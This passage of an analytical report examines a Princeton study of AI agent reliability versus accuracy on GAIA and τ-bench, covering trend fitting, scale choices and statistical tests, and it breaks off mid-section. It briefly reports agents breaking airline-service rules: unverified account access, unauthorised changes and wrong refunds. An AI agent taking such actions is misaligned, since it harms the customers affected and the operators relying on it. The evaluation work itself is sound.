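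Rabanser and colleagues describe their twelve metrics as "independent of raw accuracy". This is true if it means that accuracy does not determine an agent's reliability score. On GAIA, Princeton lists one agent with 25.7% accuracy and 0.82 overall reliability, and another with 26.3% accuracy and 0.76 reliability. The first is more consistent and more predictable, and it matches the reliability of an agent three times as accurate.

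Reliability and accuracy are related in practice. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, the correlation between them is 0.92, where 1 would mean that all the agents lie on a rising straight line. Overall reliability, expressed out of 100, rises by 0.26 points for each point of accuracy. On GAIA alone, the correlation is 0.76 and reliability rises by 0.18 points for each point of accuracy. Fifteen agents is a small sample, and two of them are GPT-5.2 at different reasoning settings, but the link is too strong to dismiss as chance.

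Some of the link between accuracy and reliability may be real, because the training that makes a model better at tasks may also make it better at judging its own work. Whatever the cause of the link, if newer agents follow the same line as the existing 15, their reliability will rise about a quarter as fast as their accuracy. The existing relationship between the two scores would be enough to explain that difference.

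The slow rise is also partly due to how the score was built. In their plain-language account, Rabanser and colleagues write that they designed the metrics so that accuracy gains do not automatically lead to reliability gains. They finalised the list of metrics before running the experiments so that their expectations about the result could not influence the choice. Even so, a score designed not to rise automatically with accuracy will usually rise more slowly than accuracy. Individual metrics that have plenty of room to rise but have not done so would be better evidence that reliability lags.

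In the final paper, Rabanser and colleagues answer a related objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, so a separate measurement is unnecessary. They agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, where an agent that always states 100% confidence is also perfectly calibrated. They compare such an agent to a classifier that makes no mistakes and so cannot make more for one group of people than for another. But they call the argument practically vacuous, because researchers keep building harder benchmarks as agents improve.

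The two GAIA agents with about 26% accuracy support that reply, and such differences are a good reason to measure reliability separately. However, accuracy constrains the scores well before it reaches 100%. Outcome consistency cannot be below 0.64 at 90% accuracy, or below 0.81 at 95%. An agent that always claims to be certain would have a predictability of 0.90 and 0.95 at those accuracy levels. New benchmarks will again leave room for the scores to differ, but as agents approach 100% accuracy on an old benchmark, its reliability trend will increasingly reflect accuracy.

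### What other weights would do

The PREreview reviewer also questions the equal weights. A bank may care far more about rule-breaking than about variable costs, while a research assistant's users may have the opposite priorities. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows how much the choice of weights can matter. On GAIA, the model scores 0.80 for predictability, joint second of the 15 agents, but only 0.61 for consistency, second from last. Its overall score of 0.79 puts it in the middle. Rabanser and colleagues themselves advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their application rather than rely on the overall score.

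The reviewer also asks whether the metrics overlap, since the overall score would count a shared property twice. On the tracker, the correlations between consistency, predictability and robustness are only 0.2 to 0.4. Predictability varies about three times as much between agents as either of the other two, which is a bigger problem because equal weights then give it much more than a third of the influence on the ranking and on any trend.

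The table shows how each score, or combination of scores, moves with accuracy across the 15 agents.

| Score | Points gained per point of accuracy | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Predictability (Brier-based) | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Calibration alone | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Discrimination alone | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Consistency | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Outcome consistency alone | 0.18 | 0.43 |
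| Robustness | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Average of consistency and robustness | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Removing predictability would cut the slope of the overall score by almost two thirds, from 0.26 to 0.09. Keeping it but replacing the Brier-based score with discrimination would cut the slope to 0.12. Doubling the weight of predictability relative to each of the other parts would raise it to 0.34. No weighting of the three parts could take it below 0.07 or above 0.59, so on this scale reliability rises more slowly than accuracy whatever the weights. How much more slowly is largely a choice about predictability. (Comparing points with points is itself a choice of scale, which the next section takes up.)

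Most people would expect a reliability trend to show how consistently agents perform across repeated runs, but a straight line fits this poorly. Outcome consistency is U-shaped, so a single weak agent can flatten the line. Removing Claude 3 Haiku would raise the slope from 0.18 to 0.32.

Among the six agents below 50% accuracy, outcome consistency falls by 0.29 points for each additional point of accuracy. Among the nine above 50%, it rises by 0.77 points. Both groups are small, and the second slope is steeper because of the agent with the lowest outcome consistency, which is just above 50% accuracy, but it is still 0.59 without that agent. The pattern is the same on GAIA alone, where each additional point of accuracy comes with a fall of 0.56 points among agents below 50% and a rise of 0.52 among those above it.

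A straight line through both groups averages a fall and a rise, so it will look flatter than the recent progress it includes.

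## How a yearly rate of improvement is fitted

A yearly rate describes how a score changes over time, whereas the slopes given so far relate reliability to accuracy. To estimate the rate, an analyst plots each model's score against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of that line is the rate, in points per year.

The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. If x is a model's release date, y is its score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then:

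slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

The fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the lines drawn from the middle of the data to each model. Each line's weight is (x − x̄)², where x is the model's date and x̄ is the average date. The oldest and newest models therefore have the most influence, and those near the average date have almost none.

For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It does this because individual benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, which is too short to show a long trend. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and scales every other score to match.

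Epoch AI finds that the best score on this index has risen by 14 points per year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. This rate is the slope of a line fitted to the scores of 13 models, each of which had the highest score of any model when it came out. The earliest is o1-mini, with 136.6 points, and the latest is Claude Fable 5, with 162.5 points in June 2026. A line drawn through only those two would rise by 14.9 points per year. The fitted line rises by 14.2 because o1-mini scored a little below it.

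### Slope and correlation

The slope measures how fast scores rise, and the correlation measures how closely the points follow the line. The two are linked by a simple formula, where r is the correlation between score and date:

slope = r × (standard deviation of scores / standard deviation of dates)

If every score were half as far from the average, the slope would halve but the correlation would stay the same. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that a trend is fast. Similarly, across the tracker's agents, reliability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.92, but the slope of reliability against accuracy was only 0.26.

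Epoch fits a separate line to the non-reasoning models that beat every earlier non-reasoning model. The table compares the two lines. The correlations and standard errors are this report's calculations from Epoch's published scores. A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate.

| Models | Points per year | Correlation with date | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
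| 10 non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| 13 reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14.2 | 0.99 | 0.6 |

The correlation r matters mainly because it affects how precisely the slope can be estimated. With n models, the standard error is the slope multiplied by √((1/r² − 1)/(n − 2)). This formula assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others, but this isn't true of record-setting models, because each one has to beat the last. A series of records can only go up, so it will correlate strongly with time even if some of the records are lucky measurements. The standard errors in the table are therefore probably too small.

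The distinction also matters for the Princeton study, in which Rabanser and colleagues report that on GAIA, reliability improves more slowly than on τ-bench and correlates less closely with accuracy. Either could be true without the other. A weak correlation would mean accuracy is a poor guide to an agent's reliability, while a shallow slope over time would mean users have to wait longer for improvement.

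### Which models to include

A line fitted to every release measures something different from a line fitted only to the best ones, because it includes the small, cheap models that companies keep releasing alongside their flagships. These models lower the line by an amount that depends on how many come out and when, so a change in release schedules can look like a change in progress.

In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers prepared their data in four ways to see whether the choice mattered:

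- Record-setters only, with one point for each model that beat all earlier ones.
- The main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- One point per day, showing the best score available on that day.
- One point per day, but with a straight line between one record and the next, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

The main conclusion, that progress had sped up on most measures, held in all four cases, but the exact rate can still shift. No model set a new record between the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Epoch's data cut-off on 1 September. Over those 12 weeks, the line fitted to the record-setting models rises another 3.3 points, while the best available score stays flat. Data limited to record-setters leaves out this pause, but a daily series of the best score up to the cut-off would include it.

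Rabanser and colleagues followed none of these rules. They picked models to cover a range of capabilities as well as release dates, because they also wanted to see how size and reasoning affect reliability. This makes the set less suitable for measuring a trend. Three of the five models from 2024 are small (Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku), but only one of the four from 2026 belongs to a smaller tier (Gemini 3.5 Flash), so some of the apparent progress could reflect a shift from small models to large ones.

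Epoch's index covers all of the Princeton models, and their scores on it rise by 16.4 points per year. Without the five small models, which include Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate is 13.8 points per year. The scores of the record-setting models from the same period rise by 15.8 points per year. The calculations for the Princeton models count GPT-5.2 once, although Princeton tested it at two reasoning settings, and use the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and the June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5.

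The Princeton selection therefore doesn't badly exaggerate progress in general capability, but a reasonable change to the list of models changes the rate by about a sixth. The early models affect the slope most. Claude 3 Haiku alone has a fifth of the weight, and the four models released before OpenAI's o1 together have just over half.

Comparing accuracy with reliability also requires fitting both lines to the same models. If an analyst fitted one line to models that set accuracy records and the other to models that set reliability records, the two rates would describe different sets of models.

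### Straight lines, bends and curves

Fitting a straight line means assuming that progress is steady. Epoch's researchers tested that assumption by comparing eight shapes. They tried a single straight line, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that could bend once, at whichever date best fit the data. The other five shapes were curves that steepen over time. The gentlest accelerates only logarithmically, an exponential curve steepens faster, and a hyperbolic curve rises to infinity by a fixed date.

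A more flexible curve will almost always fit past data better, whether or not it describes the real trend. The researchers therefore judged each curve shape by its predictions. They fitted it to the early part of the data, measured its error on models from the following six months, then added the next model to the fitted data and repeated this. They also checked whether leaving out any single observation changed which shape predicted best.

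Epoch applied this to four measures of capability. Two separate lines predicted best for three of them: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the evaluation organisation METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete half the time, here on a logarithmic scale). Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which is a set of unusual programming tasks. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, so it could easily have missed a change in slope.

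Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis allowed the index's growth rate to change once, and found about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. That analysis started in December 2021, and scores from that period are much less certain. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the interval around GPT-3.5's score is 104 to 122, compared with 144 to 149 for o3.

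The Princeton models span this change, since four are older than o1. In September 2024, Epoch's line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for non-reasoning models, equal to about four months of progress at the new rate. A single line fitted from early 2024 to mid-2026 includes that one-time jump in the yearly rate. If reasoning raised accuracy in one jump but had less effect on reliability, the two fitted rates would differ even if both scores had risen equally fast before and after the jump.

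Epoch recalculates its index 500 times from resampled data and refits the line each time. The middle 90% of the slopes is the uncertainty interval for the rate. The range for the next record-setting model's score also includes the usual scatter of models around the line. For 1 January 2027, the line predicts a score of 170, with a 90% range from 166 to 176.

### How the scale changes the ratio

The choice of units affects the comparison between accuracy and reliability more than the choice of models does. Epoch's mathematics index assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer to a given question (the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure) rise linearly with a model's ability. An increase of 1 in log-odds takes a model from 50% to 73%, but only from 90% to 96%. Steady improvement in log-odds therefore looks like a slowdown in percentage points as a model approaches 100%.

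On Princeton's leaderboard, accuracy rises from 16.7% for the lowest-ranked agent to 74.6% for the highest-ranked, and overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87. The table gives these differences on five scales to show how the choice of scale changes their ratio. These are not ratios of yearly rates, because the table compares two agents rather than two dates. The differences and ratios are our own calculations.

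| Scale | Accuracy | Reliability | Reliability change / accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of the score | 2.16 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Points (out of 100) | 57.9 | 18 | 0.31 |
| Log-odds | 2.68 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Halvings of the shortfall from 1 | 1.71 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| Odds | 2.74 | 4.47 | 1.63 |

Measured in points, reliability improves less than a third as much as accuracy. The difference is smaller when measured by how much each score's shortfall from 1 shrinks. Accuracy's shortfall drops from 0.833 to 0.254, a little more than a factor of three, and reliability's drops from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. Counted in halvings, reliability improves at 0.73 times accuracy's pace. Measured in plain odds, reliability improves more than accuracy, because odds grow very quickly as a score approaches 1.

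Counting halvings of the failure rate suits an operator who pays for every failure, because going from 20% failures to 10% saves the same share of the cost as going from 10% to 5%. Plain odds are hard to justify because they give nearly all the weight to the last few points before 100%. Log-odds are a sensible choice for accuracy, which is a success rate. They have no direct meaning for overall reliability, because it is an average of several unlike scores and not the chance of any event.

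Measuring improvement in points is the most common choice and the easiest to understand, but it treats a point of reliability as equal to a point of accuracy. The two are not comparable in that way because an agent can easily have an accuracy near 0, but hardly any agent could have an overall reliability near 0. For example, an agent that failed every task and predicted each failure with certainty would get full marks for outcome consistency and predictability.

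The ceiling also limits how much reliability can improve. An agent that starts at 0.69 can gain at most 31 points. Even if the highest-ranked agent had been perfectly reliable, its lead in reliability would have been only 0.54 times its lead in accuracy, so reliability could not have improved as fast as accuracy on this scale.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation across the models does not give a neutral comparison of the two rates, because the slope of a standardised score depends only on its correlation with date and the spread of the dates. The ratio of two such slopes is therefore the ratio of the two correlations, which shows which score tracks date more closely, not which rises faster.

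The scale also affects forecasts. Rabanser and colleagues note that extending their straight line would take agents to 100% reliability in only three years, and they do not think a linear model makes sense. A straight line in log-odds would approach 100% without reaching it.

### Testing whether two slopes differ

After settling the scale, an analyst still has to check whether the difference between the two slopes could be due to chance. Testing each slope separately doesn't answer this, because accuracy's slope could be significantly above zero and reliability's not, even if accuracy were not rising faster.

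One estimate can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them isn't significant, as *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) explains. The teaching notes *Problems with the concept of statistical significance* give the example of two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The estimate of 25 is significant, with a p-value of about 0.012 (the chance of a result at least this far from zero if there were no effect). The estimate of 10 is not, with a p-value of about 0.32. Yet if the estimates are independent, the difference of 15 has a standard error of about 14, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

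Even results that look far apart may not differ reliably. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. If two identical experiments produced these p-values, their estimates would differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of that difference.

Accuracy and reliability come from the same models, so their slopes are not independent, and a better test is available. For each model, subtract reliability (out of 100) from accuracy, then fit a line to these differences against release date. The slope of this line is exactly the accuracy slope minus the reliability slope. If it is clearly above zero, accuracy is rising faster. Its standard error follows from those of the two separate slopes:

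SE(difference)² = SE(accuracy)² + SE(reliability)² − 2ρ × SE(accuracy) × SE(reliability)

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' distances from the two lines. It is positive if models that are unusually accurate for their release date also tend to be unusually reliable.

In a hypothetical set of 15 models, accuracy rises by 20 points per year, with a standard error of 5, and reliability rises by 6, with a standard error of 4. The difference is 14. If ρ, the correlation between the two slope estimates, is 0, the standard error of the difference is 6.4, and the difference is barely significant at the 5% level. If ρ is 0.8, the standard error falls to 3 and the evidence is strong. If ρ is −0.5, the standard error rises to 7.8 and the difference is no longer significant. Reliability's slope is not significantly above zero in any of the three cases.

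For outcome consistency, ρ could plausibly be negative. Among the tracker's weaker agents, higher accuracy goes with lower consistency, so a weak model that is accurate for its age may also be inconsistent for its age. For the overall score, ρ is more likely to be positive, because predictability rises with accuracy.

This test checks whether the slopes are equal in points, which the ceiling on reliability makes unlikely. Testing a claim about their ratio requires a different version of the test. For example, Kahn's article in *Fortune* said reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on GAIA. To test that figure, an analyst would subtract half of each model's accuracy from its reliability and check whether the result has a slope of zero. Repeating this with other fractions shows which ratios the data can rule out, and the remaining ratios form a confidence interval.

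These formulas treat the scores as a fair sample of what the models can do, but each score also depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Resampling can account for the uncertainty from the choice of both models and tasks. A computer draws 15 models at random from the original 15, allowing repeats, and keeps each model's accuracy and reliability together. It draws a new set of tasks in the same way and uses that set for every model. It then recalculates all the scores, refits both lines and records the difference between the slopes. After several thousand rounds, the range containing the middle 95% of the differences is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

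Each draw must keep all runs of a task together, because outcome consistency is measured by comparing them. The two versions of GPT-5.2 should also be drawn as a pair, because drawing them separately would count the same evidence twice and make the interval too narrow.

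## What the Princeton study found

Between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose by more than 20 points a year on both of the study's benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. Overall reliability rose by about 3 points a year on GAIA and 8 or 9 on τ-bench. These rates come from straight lines fitted to Princeton's scores and the models' release dates, and are not Princeton's own figures.

### The tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 agents built on models from three companies. GPT-5.2 appears twice, at two reasoning settings.

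| Company | Small models | Flagship models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), GPT-5.2 (December 2025), GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | o1 (December 2024), GPT-5.2 medium (December 2025) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) |

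In the study, each agent attempts the 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 verified τ-bench tasks five times, with one scaffold per benchmark. It also attempts them with five paraphrases of each instruction, with reformatted data, and with a 20% chance of an injected fault in each call. Three quarters of the faults are time-outs, server errors or rate-limit errors. An agent has ten minutes for a GAIA task and five for a τ-bench task.

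The group seems to have used only three runs per task on τ-bench, instead of five, for at least some models. Princeton University reports accuracy of 20.5% in *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, 60.3% in *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and 79.5% in *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Five runs of 26 tasks would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives any of these percentages. Three runs make 78 attempts, and 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78 give all three. The models' outcome consistency scores also fit three runs but not five. GPT-5.2's accuracy on GAIA does fit five runs, so the shortfall may affect only τ-bench.

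Fewer runs increase the upward bias in outcome consistency. With three runs, differences between agents would look a third smaller than they are, instead of a fifth smaller.

### Yearly rates

| Benchmark | Accuracy, points per year | Overall reliability, points per year | Reliability's rate as a share of accuracy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 21 to 25 | 3 to 4 | about one-seventh |
| τ-bench | 23 to 25 | 8 to 9 | a little over one-third |

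The table gives ranges because some of the mid-ranked scores could only be matched to models by inference. On GAIA, however the scores are matched, accuracy rises by at least about 15 points a year and reliability by at most about 5.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy improved faster than reliability by about 20 points a year on GAIA and 15 on τ-bench. The standard errors are about 4 points a year for each accuracy rate and 1.5 for each reliability rate, so the gap is roughly three times its standard error even if the errors in the two rates are perfectly negatively correlated. The GAIA reliability rate is only just distinguishable from zero. These calculations ignore the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which matters most for τ-bench because it has only 26.

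Rabanser and colleagues describe the same pattern, with moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Models from all three companies show it. In their plain-language account of the preprint, the authors conclude that slow progress on reliability appears to be an industry-wide limitation.

### The figures in the press

Kahn describes the preprint in *Fortune*. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kahn writes that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the customer service benchmark, but he probably swapped the two figures.

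In the final scores, reliability improved about one-seventh as fast as accuracy on GAIA, the general benchmark, and more than one-third as fast on τ-bench. If Kahn's labels were right, GAIA's ratio would have fallen from one-half to one-seventh between the versions while τ-bench's more than doubled, yet the authors say the general trend held. This suggests the labels are wrong, as do the preprint's τ-bench scores. Across the 13 agents on Princeton's earlier τ-bench leaderboard, reliability rises by 0.38 points for each point of accuracy. It could hardly have risen only one-seventh as fast as accuracy over time unless the newer agents were unusually unreliable for their accuracy.

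Kahn also cites a 25% score for Gemini 3 Pro, which measures how severe the model's rule violations were, not how often it avoided them. His description of the model as "terrible at avoiding potential catastrophic mistakes, at just 25%" makes the score easy to misread. On the same leaderboard, the agent with this severity score broke no rules on 97% of tasks, so the 25% is based on only about four attempts out of 130.

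### Which scores rose

The table compares the average scores of the four 2026 models with those of the 11 earlier agents. The average release dates of the two groups are 14 months apart. The average scores come from Princeton's rounded scores.

| Score | GAIA, earlier agents | GAIA, 2026 models | τ-bench, earlier agents | τ-bench, 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38% | 73% | 56% | 82% |
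| Overall reliability | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Discrimination | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fault robustness | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Accuracy still improved faster than reliability, but by a smaller margin, when progress is measured in halvings of the shortfall from a perfect score. On GAIA, accuracy's shortfall halved 1.2 times between the two groups and reliability's halved 0.4 times, so reliability improved about a third as fast. On τ-bench, the figures are about 1.25 and 0.8, so reliability improved about two-thirds as fast.

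Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, although they note that difficulty or the test protocol may also matter. However, consistency accounts for only a small part of the difference between the benchmarks. Overall reliability rose 10 points on τ-bench between the two groups, with about 7 points coming from predictability and 2 from consistency. On GAIA, predictability contributed about 3 points and consistency less than 1. Predictability had more room to improve on τ-bench because several early agents were highly confident there but failed most tasks.

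### The newest models and their predecessors

Princeton's summary of the final version names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as models that are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The Claude scores on Princeton's GAIA leaderboard match this. Opus 4.7 appears to be the agent with 73.3% accuracy and 0.84 reliability, and Opus 4.5 appears to be the one with 68.5% accuracy and 0.85 reliability.

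Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 have almost the same overall score, and both score 0.84 on outcome consistency. Opus 4.7 handles rephrased instructions much better (0.96 against 0.77), but its calibration is far worse (0.76 against 0.97) because it is underconfident about its own work. With Opus 4.5's predictability score, Opus 4.7 would have reached 0.88 overall. The Brier score penalises underconfidence and overconfidence equally, although underconfidence wastes a reviewer's time and overconfidence lets errors through.

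GPT-5.5's scores fit the summary less well. Its GAIA reliability is 0.79, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.2 at the standard setting. The group may have compared it with GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning instead, or may have discounted an odd result, in which GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its GAIA accuracy when faults were injected. No other agent fell below 95%. That score accounts for about 4 of the 7 points between the two models. Accuracy rose by almost 30 points over the same four months, so reliability still improved much more slowly.

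### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low across all models and that even the newest models do not reliably improve on both benchmarks. A line fitted to the outcome consistency scores is flat or falls slightly on GAIA, but rises by 8 to 11 points a year on τ-bench, about as fast as overall reliability.

"Low" was a better description of the scores in the preprint, which ranged from 30% to 75%. GPT-5.5 now scores 0.83 on τ-bench, which corresponds to two runs of a task agreeing about 91% of the time, or 87% after correcting for having only three runs. On GAIA it scores 0.60, which corresponds to 80% agreement before correction. That rate would be a problem for most unattended work.

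The τ-bench scores of three models contain enough information to reconstruct how many of the 26 tasks each model always solved, sometimes solved or always failed:

| Model | Solved in all three runs | Mixed results | Failed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

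Over two years, the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five, so outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83. The number of consistent successes rose from at most three to at least 18. Nearly all the progress came from turning consistent failures into consistent successes, which does not raise outcome consistency. A user who needs the same correct result every time would have noticed a large improvement in reliability.

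### Predictability

Calibration is the clearest improvement in the study, and Rabanser and colleagues single out Anthropic's models. On τ-bench, however, they find every agent severely overconfident, with only the newer Claude models showing modest improvement.

Among the three models in the table above, calibration on τ-bench rose from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. If all three were overconfident, their average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 91%, and calibration improved because accuracy rose towards that level.

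On GAIA, by contrast, some newer models reported lower confidence. GPT-5.2's stated confidence, for example, averaged no more than about 52%. But the two Gemini models from 2026 appear to have reported near-certainty on almost every GAIA task. They were right 79% and 76% of the time, and both had calibration scores of 0.79.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench from a very low starting point. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, below the roughly 0.5 that random confidence would score, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated or got worse. Opus 4.5 scored 0.80, but Opus 4.7 scored only 0.63, and one of the new Gemini models scored 0.57.

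The group also tested whether an agent's accuracy rises if it declines the tasks it is least confident about. On GAIA, this helped most agents modestly. On τ-bench, most did no better than if they had declined tasks at random, and the group names only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 as exceptions. GPT-5.5's discrimination score is about as high as those of the two Opus models, but it is based on only 16 failed attempts. An airline could not yet rely on most of these agents to decide which customers to pass to a person.

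### Robustness

Fault robustness was near its ceiling from the start, so it had little room to improve. Even Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.00 on both benchmarks. Prompt robustness varied more, ranging from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. The four models from 2026 averaged 0.90 on that benchmark, up from 0.79 for earlier agents. On τ-bench, earlier agents already averaged 0.91, and the 2026 models did no better.

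Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each benchmark gives an agent. On τ-bench, an agent that slightly misreads a request still takes one of a few valid actions. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead it to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

The Princeton researchers find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but struggle when instructions are reworded, but the two tests are not equally severe. The paraphrase test rewrites the instruction for every task, whereas the fault test, if it follows the published pseudocode, lets an error through in only about 2% of calls. The results therefore do not show that models handle faults better than paraphrases of comparable severity.

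### Safety

All agents scored at least 0.99 for safety on GAIA, so only τ-bench is a useful test of safety. GPT-4o checked the full record of each attempt for violations such as accessing an account without verifying the customer's identity, making changes without permission or refunding the wrong amount. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

The improvement since early 2024 is large. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of attempts, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. The last two figures are four and five attempts out of 78, so they do not show a difference between the two models.

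Rabanser and colleagues report that most violations are of low to moderate severity, but their published severity scores seem inconsistent with this. They weight low-severity violations at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1. The average weight is 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.63 for GPT-5.2 and 0.60 for GPT-5.5, so the average violation is worse than medium. To average above 0.5, each GPT model must have committed at least one high-severity violation. Newer models break far fewer rules, but there is little sign that their remaining violations are less serious. The scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which limits how far they can be trusted.

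### Model size and reasoning

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more.

Consistent failure could produce the same pattern. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.84, the same as Opus 4.7's, but it solves only 13% of tasks, while Opus 4.7 solves 73%. Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku's actions also vary more between runs than any other agent's, which is the opposite of what the paper's explanation predicts. Size is also hard to separate from age, because the average release date is January 2025 for the study's small models, June 2025 for flagship models and September 2025 for reasoning models.

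Reasoning models are generally more reliable than other models, but their lead in reliability is smaller than their lead in accuracy. The group found that reasoning did not significantly improve predictability on GAIA or consistency on τ-bench.

Comparing one model at two settings rules out model age as a cause of any difference. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives preprint results for GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting.

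| GPT-5.2 on τ-bench | Standard setting (final version) | Very high reasoning (preprint) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Consistency of action mix | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Consistency of resources | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With more reasoning, the model judged its own work better but behaved slightly less consistently, in line with the study's general finding. The difference in accuracy is so small that it could be due to chance, and the two sets of runs come from different versions of the study.

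### From the preprint to the final version

The final version covers 24 months of releases by the authors' count, up from 18 in the preprint. It adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and drops Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 at the very high reasoning setting.

The corrected formula raised outcome consistency by giving credit to tasks with mixed results. In the preprint-era scores of Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model's outcome consistency is 0.42 because all five runs agreed on 11 of the 26 tasks. The same runs would score between 0.45 and 0.63 under the corrected formula, depending on how they split on the other 15 tasks.

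Repairing the GAIA scaffold may have changed the scores even more. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, which dates from the preprint, the agent that appears to be Opus 4.5 scores 0.72 for the mix of its actions and 0.54 for their order. Its final scores are 0.89 for the mix and 0.75 for the order. The outcome formula does not affect either score, so a change in the scaffold or in how the group ran the tests must have made the same model look much more consistent. Its accuracy fell from 71.5% to 68.5%.

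The study's main finding, that reliability rises more slowly than accuracy, still holds on both benchmarks after these changes. The new models widened the gap on GAIA by gaining much accuracy and little reliability. If Kahn did swap the benchmarks, reliability improved at about one-seventh the rate of accuracy on GAIA in both versions, while on τ-bench the ratio fell from one-half to a little over one-third. The scores themselves were less stable. Opus 4.5's average outcome consistency across the two benchmarks rose from 0.73 in the preprint to 0.83 in the final version, although the model had not changed.

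## Sources of error when models of different ages are compared

A trend across model releases can be wrong by chance, because it is based on a limited number of models and tasks. This can make the estimated rate of improvement too high or too low. The trend can also be wrong because old and new models differ in more than age. These differences can bias the rate in one direction, and adding more models with the same imbalance would not remove this bias.

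### Chance and the number of models

Models released at the same time do not all get the same score, so a different selection of models would have produced a different line. The standard error of the slope measures how far it would typically move:

standard error = s / (standard deviation of dates × √n)

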